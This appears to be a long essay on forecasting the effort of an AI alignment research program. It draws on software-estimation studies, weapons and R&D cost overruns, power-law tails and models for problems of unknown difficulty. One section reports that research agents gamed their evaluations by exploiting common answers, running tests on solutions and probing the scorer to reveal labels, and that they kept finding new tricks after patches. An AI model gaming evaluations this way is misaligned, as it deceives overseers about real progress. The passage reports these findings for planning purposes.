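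An alignment team could use the same points for people and AI agents and measure the hours per point separately for each. It would have to re-estimate the points if a new agent became much faster at writing code but no faster at judging results. Relative estimates also have their own biases. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that when software professionals compared two projects, one group judged project A to be 78% of project B on average, while another judged B to be 70% of A. People also tend to see tasks as more similar in size than they are, so they underestimate tasks that are much larger than the reference task. Estimates in story points don't seem to be more accurate than estimates in hours.

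### A task list for an alignment program

An estimate for an alignment program that ends with a safety assessment could start from six tasks. Two studies of AI agents provide durations for some of them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, teams of five agents looked for training methods that would reduce one measurable failure at a time. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents work on training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one.

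| Task | Recorded duration |
|---|---|
| Build evaluations | No known figure |
| Generate methods | Up to 8 researcher-hours per human idea (agents' time is in the next row) |
| Run experiments | Up to 240 agent-hours per failure, or 800 agent-hours for weak-to-strong training |
| Check results | No known figure |
| Test transfer to larger models | No known figure |
| Assemble the safety assessment | No known figure |

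The 240 agent-hours come from five agents running for 48 hours, and include inventing and testing methods. Repeating the search for ten failures would take at most 2,400 agent-hours, plus the time of the four agents that reviewed the literature before each search. The agents trained a model for about half an hour per method and scored roughly 150 methods, so the training for one failure took about 75 hours on a single chip.

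Most of these figures are limits the researchers set on how long the agents could work, so they don't measure how long the task needed. The time taken to reach a fixed result is more useful to a planner. For the seven failures on which human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

The same study also ran 12 agents for a week (up to 2,016 agent-hours) on each of two larger models to reduce all ten failures together. In another test, agents worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Those runs were new searches on larger models, so their durations don't show how long it takes to test whether a method found on a small model still works on a large one.

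The tasks that seem to need the most human work have no figures. Wen and colleagues mention substantial effort to make their tests hard to cheat on, and say that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them, but they don't give the hours for either. The overall safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe also has no recorded duration. A planner who added up only the known figures would have a fair estimate of the agents' search time but would count almost none of the human time. Teams could fix this most easily by recording the hours they spend building evaluations and checking results.

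### Tasks that nobody could have listed

Even complete records would cover only the kinds of tasks earlier teams had encountered. Wen and colleagues removed the answers from the agents' workspace and tried to remove patterns that would reveal them. The agents still found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On programming questions, they wrote tests and ran the proposed solutions to see which worked. They also changed single answers in their submissions and watched how the score changed, which revealed the correct labels.

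None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. After they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. A task list written in advance might have included "build the tests", but not two rounds of repairs. The researchers eventually limited the agents' search to the chat dataset, because it was harder to cheat on, and kept the mathematics and programming datasets to check whether the methods worked elsewhere.

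Testing transfer also created more work. Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect their way of getting the model's judgments was too simple, and they name two others they haven't tried. A planner who had listed "test transfer" as one task would now have at least two more to add.

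This can affect the total more than errors in the individual estimates do. Suppose a plan has 100 tasks of similar size and each finished task, planned or not, creates *m* new ones on average. The total number of tasks is then

100 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = 100/(1 − *m*)

as long as *m* is below 1. The total is 125 tasks if *m* is 0.2, 200 if it is 0.5 and 1,000 if it is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, new tasks appear at least as fast as the team finishes old ones, and the expected total has no limit. The forecast is most sensitive where research is least predictable, since raising *m* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total.

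A team can measure *m* once the work has begun. If it has finished 30 of 100 planned tasks and added 12 unplanned ones, *m* is 0.4. Each of the 82 remaining tasks will become an average of 1/(1 − 0.4) = 1.67 tasks, so the team should expect about 137 more tasks instead of the 70 left in the original plan. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen recommend extrapolating from the first stage of a project when there are no relevant records. The first stage of an alignment program may be misleading, though, because small models are easier to experiment on than the large ones that come later.

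The size of a task can also change as researchers learn more about the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, so half-hour training runs and fixed benchmarks may not be enough to study them. Lengthening a hundred experiments from half an hour to two days each would raise their total running time from 50 hours to 4,800. Other failures have no benchmark yet, so someone would have to build an evaluation before agents could look for a fix.

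A task list written for a budget may also work poorly as instructions for agents. During development, Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse with a fixed sequence of steps (propose an idea, plan, write code, test, train, analyse) than with no prescribed steps. The fixed sequence led them to run full experiments before testing the assumption behind an idea. Without it, they ran quick, small tests first and dropped or changed the ideas that failed. They also did much worse when they had to choose from a large pool of specific ideas written in advance. These observations come from small development runs, but they suggest that planners should plan for a number of attempts and let the agents decide what to try in each.

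## Which method has the smaller errors

Most software estimates come from judgment, so the accuracy of estimates in ordinary software projects is the standard other methods have to beat. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen (2003) compared ten surveys of companies and projects and concluded that 60–80% of projects exceed their budget or schedule, and that the average overrun is 30–40%. Three North American surveys found average overruns of 33% or 34%.

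None of the surveys drew a random sample, and managers who report on their own projects may understate their overruns. Most of the evidence suggests that larger projects overrun more. In a Dutch survey, 28% of all projects overran by 10% or more, compared with 55% of those that took over 200 person-months (about 17 researcher-years).

### The disputed Standish figure

In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported a much higher and better-known figure, an average cost overrun of 189%. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken give several reasons to doubt it.

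Standish described the figure inconsistently, sometimes as an overrun of 189% and sometimes as a cost of 189% of the estimate, which is an overrun of only 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown, they got about 89%. Even that is probably too high, because Standish had asked executives to "share failure stories" and seems to have had no category for projects that finished under budget. It also left successful projects out of the average, though they made up only 16% of the sample.

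Later Standish surveys reported overruns of 142% for 1996, 69% for 1998 and 43% for 2002. Companies are unlikely to have halved their overruns in two years, so the decline may reflect a more representative choice of projects. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because Standish refused to disclose its methods. The earlier figure has also made poor estimates look acceptable. A report on one project excused a 146% overrun because it was below the industry average.

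### Experts against models

Jørgensen's 2007 review found 16 studies that compared the accuracy of expert judgment and formal models. The experts' average accuracy was higher in ten studies and the models' in six. Jørgensen's earlier review, *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), found that experts were more accurate in five studies, models were more accurate in five, and there was no difference in five.

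The count depends partly on how reviewers score a study that tested several models. In a study of 140 maintenance projects, the mean absolute percentage error was 40% for an analogy model, 57% for the company's experts, and 71% for the best model based on function points. The 2004 review counted this study in favour of models, but the 2007 review, which compared the average model with the average expert, counted it in favour of experts.

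Choosing a good model or a good expert seems to matter more than choosing between models and experts. The most accurate model beat the average expert in seven of the eight studies that allow the comparison. In the only two studies that allow a comparison with individual experts, the best expert beat every model and the worst expert lost to every model. A planner can't know in advance who will be best, but past accuracy helps a little in predicting it. Among twenty software professionals, the correlation between past and future accuracy was 0.40. Comparing past errors correctly identified the more overoptimistic of two people 68% of the time.

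Counting studies also gives a small study as much weight as a large one. Jørgensen therefore averaged the errors from the twelve studies that reported a mean absolute percentage error, weighting each study by its number of observations. The average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without one laboratory study, it was 78% for both. In that study, five professionals and two models estimated ten finished projects. One professional, whose experience was in military software, had a mean error of 1,107%, and the COCOMO model had a mean error of 758%. The best professional had an error of 32%.

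Of the six field studies, three favored models and three favored experts, and none found a large difference. The comparisons aren't entirely fair, because companies choose which method to use on each project. In one study of 18 projects, the model's error was 7% and the experts' was 18%, but only estimators with experience of similar projects had used the model. On projects where the estimator had such experience, the experts' error was 10%. In another company, estimates based on function points had an error of 10%, compared with 20% for experts. Applying the same method exactly as the textbooks prescribe gave an error of 58%, so the company's staff were probably adding a good deal of their own judgment.

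### Why laboratory errors are larger

Experts had a mean error of 157% in four laboratory studies that gave them only the information the models used, usually a list of project attributes. In the studies where they had more information than the models used, their mean error was 36%. An estimator in a real company can read the full specification, question the client and consider who will do the work.

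This comparison exaggerates the value of inside knowledge. Without the expert in military software, the average laboratory error falls from 157% to about 106%. The projects may also have differed in difficulty. And field estimates, unlike laboratory estimates of finished projects, can influence the work they predict, since a team with a budget of 500 hours may simplify the product to stay within it.

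The error measure also magnifies some of the laboratory results, because it gives more weight to overestimates than to underestimates. In one experiment, 14 project leaders estimated a project that had taken eight person-months. Their mean estimate was 28.4 person-months, an error of 255%. Jørgensen gives 30–40% as the typical error in the field, but that range comes from surveys of overruns, which are a different measure.

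Models benefit from a different kind of local knowledge, gained through calibration. Models with generic constants were less accurate than the average expert in four studies, more accurate in one and had mixed results in one. Models built only from the records of the organisation, or of similar ones, were more accurate than the average expert in four studies, less accurate in two and had mixed results in three. The difference can be large. In one experiment, COCOMO's error was 619%, while a model built from one expert's earlier estimates had an error of 53% and the expert's own error was 31%.

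### Combining estimates

Suppose a task takes 100 hours, an expert estimates 70 and a model estimates 150. The average of the two estimates is 110, which is closer than either. If both estimates are too high or both are too low, the average is no closer than the better one. But its error is never larger than the average of the two errors, so averaging limits the risk for a planner who can't tell which method to trust.

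Jørgensen's review includes four studies of combined estimates. One used two test sets of 26 tasks from a single company and added up the errors in hours:

| Method | Total error, first set | Total error, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 296 | 410 |
| Analogy model | 254 | 360 |
| Regression | 241 | 223 |
| Average of all three | 214 | 226 |

The average was best on the first set and almost tied with regression on the second. When one method was badly wrong, at least one of the others usually did much better. The researchers looked for a rule for choosing a method for a given task but didn't find one.

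People can also combine estimates in their heads. In another study, 68 professionals had a mean error of 243% when working without a model. After they saw an analogy model's estimate, their error was 126%, lower than the model's own 154%. With a regression model, their error was 136%, slightly higher than the model's own 127%. The professionals thought the models had not helped them. In the other two studies, the combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method.

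### Boehm's case for models and Jørgensen's for judgment

In 2009 Jørgensen debated these results in *IEEE Software* with Boehm, who created COCOMO. Both favoured combining methods in practice, but they disagreed about which method companies and researchers should try to improve.

Jørgensen argued for expert judgment over formal models of software effort. Few companies used the models, although they had existed for more than 40 years and been the subject of over a thousand studies and reports. The relation between effort and size varied across 12 data sets, and it can change within one organisation when the technology changes. Experts also know things that formulas leave out, such as a conflict between the project leader and the best programmer. Only 15% of journal papers on software effort estimation had analysed judgment, so Jørgensen expected that checklists and structured group discussions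 had more room to improve judgment than there was to improve the models.

Boehm didn't think that ten studies out of 16 settled the matter, because estimates of finished projects may not resemble estimates made at the start of real projects. Judgment was also doing badly in practice. In an analysis of 50 completed projects, only four estimates were within 10% of the actual figure. Boehm blamed some of the models' poor results on misuse. Some evaluators had counted code or working hours in ways that didn't match COCOMO's definitions, which in one case changed the data by a factor of three. Others had tested only the basic version. Basic COCOMO came within a factor of 1.3 of the actual effort for 29% of Boehm's original projects, and a version with 15 more inputs did so for 78%, but this isn't a fair test because the model was based on those same projects.

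Boehm's strongest argument was that a manager who wants a lower estimate from a model has to change the size or one of the ratings openly, while an expert can give in to pressure. Jørgensen replied that the inputs are also judgments and that people can distort them too. That is true, but a changed input leaves a record that a reviewer can question.

By 2009, Boehm had given up his belief that comparing estimates with outcomes would eventually make estimators almost perfect, because software development kept changing too quickly. The alternative was to fix the budget and let the scope vary, by ranking the features and dropping the least important ones if the work ran late. An alignment team could rank the behaviours it plans to test in the same way, but it couldn't drop any that a safety assessment depends on.

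Alignment research is changing faster than software did in 2009, which weakens the case both for a formula fitted to old projects and for experts whose experience comes from those projects.

### How often intervals contain the outcome

People who give a prediction interval are usually too confident in it. According to Jørgensen's review, 90% intervals for software effort contain the actual figure only 60–70% of the time. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates*, collected results from several studies:

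| Estimators | Stated confidence | Intervals that contained the actual effort |
|---|---|---|
| Student programmers | 98% | 60% |
| The same, after training | 98% | 70% |
| Student projects, by activity | 90% | 62% |
| Industry projects, by activity | "Almost certain" | 35% |
| 12 professionals, tasks 1–10 | 90% | 64% |
| The same, tasks 21–30 | 90% | 81% |

The 12 professionals were still overconfident after 20 tasks, even though they learned the actual effort after each one. Most people in industry get no such feedback. In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken looked at more than 100 projects in six organisations. About 30% of the projects had set intervals for individual activities, but only three had recorded the actual effort in a way that allowed a comparison.

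Some people also have a motive for giving narrow intervals. One professional felt that a very wide interval "indicates a total lack of competence". But anyone can be right 90% of the time with intervals too wide to be useful for planning, so Jørgensen and colleagues measure width as well as the share of outcomes that fall inside the intervals. They note that intervals from formal models tend to be more accurate than people's, but are sometimes meaninglessly wide.

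One remedy is to set the interval from past errors. Jørgensen and Moløkken tested a mild version with 19 teams that estimated the same web project. Nine of the teams first had to recall how far similar projects had missed their estimates. On average, they recalled that 14% of those projects had overrun by more than 100%, which implies that a maximum with a 10% chance of being exceeded should be at least double the estimate. Their mean maximum was only 146% of the estimate, compared with 150% for the other teams. Recalling the errors did raise the mean minimum, from 71% to 88%, so the intervals became narrower.

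Remembering past errors is therefore not enough, and the planner has to calculate the limits from them. Take the ten projects used earlier to illustrate reference classes, whose overruns ranged from −10% to 300%. For a new project with an estimate of 10 researcher-years, the same range runs from 9 to 40. If the new project is drawn from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the ranking, so it has a 9/11 chance, or 82%, of falling inside. With *n* past projects, the chance is

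(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1)

and a 90% interval needs 19 of them, more than an alignment team is likely to finish before its agents change.

### Language models as estimators

A language model can estimate a task's effort from its description within seconds. Several tests in 2025 and 2026 evaluated these estimates, but only some compared them with recorded times.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* compared a model's time estimates with developers' own estimates on 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects, for which the developers had also tracked their actual time. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, was given only the title and description of each task. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers, who knew the code. The gap was wider on a logarithmic scale, where the correlation was 0.46 for the model and 0.67 for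 the developers. The model overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Giving it ten examples with their true durations raised the logarithmic correlation only to 0.48 and lowered the rank correlation to 0.39.

Correlation shows whether an estimator can tell large tasks from small ones, but not whether the estimates are biased. Someone who doubled every correct figure would still have a perfect correlation. Correlation also depends on what the estimates are compared with. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) found a logarithmic correlation of 0.83 between a model's estimates and 34 estimates by staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This doesn't show that the model did better than the developers, whose correlation was 0.67, because the staff estimates could themselves be wrong.

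Two studies of agile software development tested language models on estimates for small pieces of work. In *Agile Story Point Estimation with Large Language Models*, Shetty, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) gave four models descriptions of work from 16 projects. Without any examples, the models predicted story points better than a conventional system trained on 80% of each project's data, and five examples improved their predictions further. Developers had assigned the points in advance, so the models were predicting developers' estimates, not the actual effort. In *An LLM-based multi-agent framework for agile effort estimation* (2025), training on a project's own data reduced the mean error from 1,170% to 149% in one project and from 246% to 41% in another.

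Models seem less reliable on kinds of work that people find hard to time. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long people would need for programming tasks and computer security challenges. The estimates for the programming tasks were too similar to tell the longer tasks apart. Those for the security challenges were in roughly the right order but consistently too high.

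The researchers did better with a formula. They measured each task's difficulty by which AI models could solve it, and used 170 tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into time. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by about 2.26. For 92.3% of the security challenges, the estimate was between half and twice the first human solver's time. The formula is of limited use for planning, because models have to attempt a task before anyone can estimate its human time, and the test left out challenges that no model solved.

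Agents can also forecast their own running time, which a planner needs to budget agent-hours. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents in separate runs with no time limit.

| Agent | Typical error | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | factor of 2.6 | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | factor of 2.9 | 66% |
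| GPT-5.6 Sol | factor of 3.8 | 83% |

Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average for both short and long tasks, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias but not the scatter. Older models were further off on very short tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that leading models' median forecasts were four to six times too high, apparently because the models were predicting how long a person would take.

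People usually underestimate how long work will take. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a finance professional's estimates for a set of financial tasks averaged 12.5 hours, but analysts needed more than 18, an overrun of at least 44%. A language model may not share this optimism, so a planner shouldn't add the usual allowance for overruns to its forecast.

Giving agents a time budget doesn't fix the problem either. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, Astra's working time was usually within 5% of the target. But in 14 of 158 transcripts, it appeared to finish early and then waited. In those cases, the forecast of agent-hours would have been accurate even though the work took less time.

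### The results side by side

The table shows the main results, including some from the earlier sections on analogy, formulas and task lists. MAPE stands for mean absolute percentage error.

| Method | Setting | Sample | Error measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice, mostly judgment | Surveys of companies | 3 surveys | Average overrun | 33–34% |
| Expert judgment | Laboratory and field | 12 studies | Weighted MAPE | 99%, or 78% without one study |
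| Formal models | Laboratory and field | 12 studies | Weighted MAPE | 107%, or 78% without one study |
| Bottom-up | Experiment in one company | 7 estimates | MAPE | 26% |
| Top-down, similar project remembered | Same experiment | 2 estimates | MAPE | 12% |
| Top-down, no such project | Same experiment | 5 estimates | MAPE | 67% |
| COCOMO II | Finished projects | 265 projects | Error as a share of random guessing's | 3–34% |
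| Most similar past project | Finished projects | 265 projects | Error as a share of random guessing's | 22–49% |
| Average of experts and two models | Tasks in one company | 2 sets of 26 tasks | Total error | 214 and 226 hours |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Software tasks | 1,000 tasks | Rank correlation | 0.44 (developers 0.50) |
| Agents forecasting their own running time | Mostly computer tasks | 222 tasks | Typical factor | 2.6–3.8 |

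Rows with different error measures can't be ranked against each other. Even the rows that use MAPE come from different projects, so bottom-up estimation's 26% doesn't show that it is three times as accurate as expert judgment in general. Most bottom-up estimates are also expert judgment. The results for COCOMO II and for estimating from the most similar project can be compared, but both methods were given the actual size of each finished program, which a planner would have to guess.

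The fairest comparisons are between methods that estimated the same work with the same information. In these comparisons, bottom-up estimates had smaller errors than top-down ones when nobody remembered a similar project, and averaging several methods was about as accurate as the best single method. None of the samples includes an alignment program, and the largest tests of language models used tasks that take hours or days rather than researcher-years.

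## Errors in first-of-a-kind research and problems of unknown difficulty

Most of the estimators in those comparisons were predicting the effort for ordinary software, a familiar kind of work. An alignment program includes some familiar work, such as running established tests on a new model, and some work that nobody has tried. In records from weapons programs, chemical plants and industrial laboratories, estimation errors grow as the work becomes less familiar.

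### Novelty and underestimation

RAND, a research organisation, advised the US Air Force on weapons development, so its analysts needed to know how far they could trust early predictions. Two of them, Marshall and Meckling, compared the earliest and latest available production cost figures for 22 aircraft and missiles in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). The latest figure was on average 6.5 times the earliest, or 4.1 times excluding one missile whose cost had risen 57.6-fold.

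Inflation explained a small part of this. A larger part came from the military buying fewer units than planned, which raised the average cost per unit. Two analysts separately adjusted for both effects and got average ratios of 3.2 and 2.4. Marshall and Meckling describe these as increases of 240 to 300%, but a cost of 2.4 times the estimate is an increase of 140%.

Technical experts also sorted the 22 items by how large a technical advance each one required.

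| Technical advance | Items | Latest cost ÷ earliest estimate (first analyst) | Same ratio (second analyst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

New cargo planes often used engines already flying in other aircraft, while the early missiles needed guidance computers and propulsion systems with little precedent. The experts who sorted the programs may have already known which ones had gone badly, and that would exaggerate the pattern.

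Marshall and Meckling believe that estimators priced the original designs fairly well and that most of the error came from later design changes. A guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds ended up weighing a ton, and a program planned around 15 test articles needed 45.

Some of the optimism was probably deliberate. Contractors wanted their proposals accepted, and they lost little by estimating too low because the government reimbursed their costs. The figures also cover production costs rather than development costs, though Marshall and Meckling report much the same pattern for development. Their study left out basic research, but not because they thought it was more predictable.

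Industrial laboratories had smaller overruns, but the pattern was similar. *Characteristics and Implications of Forecasting Errors in the Selection of R&D Projects* (Meadows and Marquis, 1968) analysed 144 projects from five company laboratories. In one chemical laboratory, projects suggested by customers cost 1.27 times their estimates, those suggested by the marketing department cost 2.02 times, and those suggested by the laboratory's own staff cost 2.20 times. Meadows and Marquis think customers mostly asked for changes to existing products while the laboratory staff proposed harder problems, but they did not measure difficulty directly.

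### Early and late estimates

Estimates improve as people learn more about the work. The best evidence comes from a later RAND study of pioneer process plants, which are chemical, oil and minerals plants that use new technology. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) draws on records of 44 plants in North America, and its cost analysis covers 106 estimates for 40 of them.

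| When the estimate was made | Estimates | Accuracy the industry expected | Average share of actual cost | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 7 | ±40% | 49% | 23 |
| Second stage | 18 | ±30% | 62% | 23 |
| Third stage | 30 | ±20% | 78% | 15 |
| Fourth stage | 27 | ±10% | 83% | 12 |
| After detailed engineering | 24 | ±5% | 93% | 8 |

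An estimate equal to 49% of the actual cost means an overrun of 104%. The industry expected early estimates to be imprecise but assumed they would be too high about as often as too low.

Estimators often blamed such overruns on inflation, new regulations, bad weather, strikes or decisions to build a different plant. Merrow and colleagues removed the effects of all these factors before calculating the figures in the table. The factors together accounted for only about a quarter of the total underestimation.

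The weapons data show the same effect of timing. For three of the ten items that needed a large technical advance, the earliest surviving estimate was made late in the program, and the final ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. Excluding those three raises the averages for large advances from 5.0 to 6.7 and from 3.4 to 4.4.

Forecasts are also more accurate when they cover a shorter stretch of work. One laboratory that Meadows and Marquis studied predicted costs only a year ahead, and its forecasts explained 57–74% of the variation in actual costs. Whole-project forecasts at the other chemical laboratories explained at most 25%. An alignment planner could therefore commit to a figure for the next stage and give a wide range for the rest.

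Development time overran less than cost. Marshall and Meckling found that the ten weapons with usable dates took 1.5 times as long to develop as predicted on average, and 2.5 times as long in the worst case. The weapons mostly came close to their promised performance, because the military penalised contractors more for missing it than for going over budget. A team that can't lower the standard of its safety assessment should likewise expect any trouble to lead to extra effort and delay.

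### A formula for the error

Merrow and colleagues used regression to predict how far off each estimate would be. Their equation is

estimate ÷ actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297*N* − 0.0213*I* − 0.0114*S* + 0.00111*C* − *dP*

*N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology nobody has used commercially. *I* is a rating, from 0 to 5, of the trouble that impurities caused during development. *S* is the number of linked process steps, and *C* is the percentage of three minor cost items that the estimate included. *P* measures how poorly the project is defined, from 2 for a plant with completed engineering and a well-studied site to 8 for one with neither. The coefficient of *P*, *d*, is 0.0401 for a process that the company has developed and 0.0636 for one still in research and development.

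The next table applies the equation to three imaginary plants, each with six process steps and a $100 million estimate that includes one of the three minor items.

| Plant | *N* | *I* | *P* | Estimate ÷ actual | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard technology, fully defined | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.01 | $99 million |
| Half new technology, fully defined | 50 | 3 | 2 | 0.80 | $125 million |
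| Half new technology, still in research, barely defined | 50 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 | $231 million |

New technology adds about a quarter to the cost even when the plans are complete. If the process is still in research and the plans are vague, the expected cost more than doubles.

The equation explains 83% of the variation in the ratio and predicted it to within 10 percentage points for 83% of the estimates. But Merrow and colleagues tested it on the data they had fitted it to, which often included several estimates from the same plant, so it would probably do worse on new plants. A 10-point error also matters more when the ratio is low. For the third plant, it means the cost could be between $189 million and $303 million.

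Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own projects, and an alignment team couldn't borrow these coefficients. But it could copy the two main measurements, because both are available when someone makes the estimate. With each forecast, the team would record what share of the budget depends on untested methods and how much of the plan is settled, such as which model it will assess and which evaluations it will use.

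More than half of the plants also missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up.

### What remains after correcting for bias

Marshall and Meckling warn that multiplying early estimates by the average ratio of final cost to estimate removes only the average error. In the second analyst's figures for weapons with a large technical advance, that ratio is 3.4. After every early estimate is multiplied by 3.4, final costs still range from 24% to 206% of the corrected estimates. On a logarithmic scale, one standard deviation of the remaining error is a factor of about 2.4, compared with about 1.4 for small advances.

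Industrial laboratories had the same problem. Meadows and Marquis obtained the 25% figure for the best forecasts of whole projects after applying the best straight-line correction. Thomas (1971), in *Some Evidence on the Accuracy of Forecasts for R & D Projects*, noted that evidence on industrial research was limited but pointed to very inaccurate cost estimates.

Meadows and Marquis recommend setting forecast ranges from past errors. In one chemical laboratory, 38% of projects stayed within their cost estimates and 25% cost more than 2.4 times the estimate.

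Such ranges cover the cost of a project but not the chance that it produces anything. The laboratories' forecasts of technical and commercial success didn't usefully distinguish successful projects from failures, and failed projects cost more on average. Companies typically spent over half their development money on projects that never became successful products, so the total spending per success was more than twice the average cost of a successful project.

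### Rare, very large overruns

An average and a typical error describe most projects, but they can hide a few that go extremely wrong. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) collected data on 5,392 IT projects that companies and US government agencies finished between 2002 and 2014. They had both the estimated and the actual cost for 4,677 of these projects.

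The median project cost exactly what people had estimated, but the average overrun was 80%, more than double the usual average of 30–40% in software surveys. The most extreme case was a small customisation job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. This one project raised the sample's average overrun by six percentage points.

The typical project in a separate sample of 1,355 public-sector IT projects also had no cost overrun, although these projects were large, averaging $130 million. If the errors had followed a distribution without a heavy tail, about 99% of projects would have finished between 30% under budget and 25% over it. Instead, 18% of all projects and 41% of data management projects overran by more than 25%.

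Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the largest overruns follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a value falls by the same factor each time the value doubles. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimates, the chance that the ratio of actual to estimated cost exceeds *r* is

(*r*/2)^(−1.3)

The paper's exponent of 2.3 describes the density of projects at each ratio. The exponent for exceeding a ratio is one lower, or 1.3, so each doubling of *r* divides the number of projects that exceed it by 2^1.3, or about 2.5. Of the projects that cost more than twice their estimates, about 5% would cost more than 20 times their estimates.

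The paper puts 26.5% of the observations in this tail. The *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that these are 495 of the 1,870 projects that overran. Those 495 are 10.6% of all 4,677 projects.

On the fitted curve, projects in the tail cost an average of 2 × 1.3/0.3 = 8.7 times their estimates. If the other 89% of projects matched their estimates on average, all projects together would average 0.106 × 8.7 + 0.894 × 1 = 1.8 times their estimates, which matches the recorded figure. The tail could therefore account for the entire average overrun, and a planner who prepared only for the typical project would budget nothing for that overrun.

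The average is also unstable. A power law with an exponent between 2 and 3 has a finite mean but infinite variance, so a single new project can noticeably change the average even in a large sample. The tail's average also drops from 22 to 6 if the exponent is 2.5 instead of 2.1, and the fit is too uncertain to rule out either exponent.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and argue that overruns have no finite average. When they fitted only the projects above a cut-off between 7.1 and 18.8 times the estimate, the power law's exponent fell below 2, which implies an infinite mean. This result rests on few projects, since the main fit implies only about 95 above 7.1. An organisation would also cancel a project before its cost became infinite, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects. A finite average probably exists, but a record of 20 or 50 projects is too small to establish it.

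Cost may have a heavier tail than effort or elapsed time. The fitted exponent for effort was 2.6, based on only 158 projects. For elapsed time it was 3.3, which is high enough for the variance to be finite.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns spread through systems whose parts depend on each other. They simulated projects with 300 components, one linked to 25 others and another to 75, and let an overrun in one random component spread through the links. The total costs also followed a power law. The simulation shows that this mechanism could produce a power-law tail, but the researchers chose the links and allowed the first overrun to be as large as the worst one in their data.

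### When nobody knows the order of magnitude

All of these corrections start from an estimate, but for some research questions nobody can give an estimate they would trust even to within a factor of ten. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, Global Priorities Project, 2014) gives the examples of building an economical fusion reactor, proving the Goldbach conjecture and writing down a concrete description of human values.

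The essay proposes a deliberately simple model in which each problem has a difficulty *D*, the amount of resources needed to solve it completely. Any smaller amount achieves nothing. The model is for problems where *D* could plausibly be in any of several orders of magnitude. As a rough test, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no range from *X* to 10*X* should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

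Cotton-Barratt recommends a log-uniform distribution as an approximation for problems of unknown difficulty. Under this distribution, the required effort *D* is as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000, and every doubling of the total effort adds the same chance of success.

Suppose that before work starts, *D* could be anything from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years, with a 25% chance for each of the four tenfold steps in that range. Researchers then spend 1,000 researcher-years without success, which rules out the first step and raises the chance of each of the other three to one third. Doubling the effort to 2,000 covers log₁₀(2) = 0.301 of the next step, so the chance of success is 0.301/3, or about 10%.

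The general formula follows in the same way. If *D* lies between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time the total effort reaches *z* is

ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*)

If researchers have already spent *z* without success and continue until the total is *k* times as large, their chance is the probability that *D* lies between *z* and *kz*, divided by the probability that it exceeds *z*:

[ln(*kz*/*x*) − ln(*z*/*x*)] / [ln(*y*/*x*) − ln(*z*/*x*)] = ln(*k*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

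In the example, this is ln(2)/ln(1,000) = 0.693/6.908, or 10%. The lower limit *x* cancels out, so people no longer need to agree on how easy the problem might have been.

| Total effort (researcher-years) | Chance of success, after 1,000 without any |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 33% |
| 31,600 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

The median difficulty is now 31,600 researcher-years, but the mean is about 145,000 because the hardest cases need much more work. Someone who used a single guess of 1,500 researcher-years instead of the whole range would be certain that the second thousand researcher-years would solve the problem.

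The chance of solving the problem in the next researcher-year is about 1 in 6,900, and it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the effort already spent. Bergal's half-life for mathematical conjectures instead implies a constant chance per year.

### How far the 10% depends on the assumptions

The log-uniform distribution is convenient but isn't derived from data on real problems. Another candidate is the Pareto distribution, a power law without an upper limit. It gives a *k*-fold increase in total effort a 1 − *k*^(−*s*) chance of success, where a smaller *s* means a heavier tail. A planner with a rough best guess might prefer a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The table compares these distributions after 1,000 researcher-years without success, using bell curves with a standard deviation of a factor of ten.

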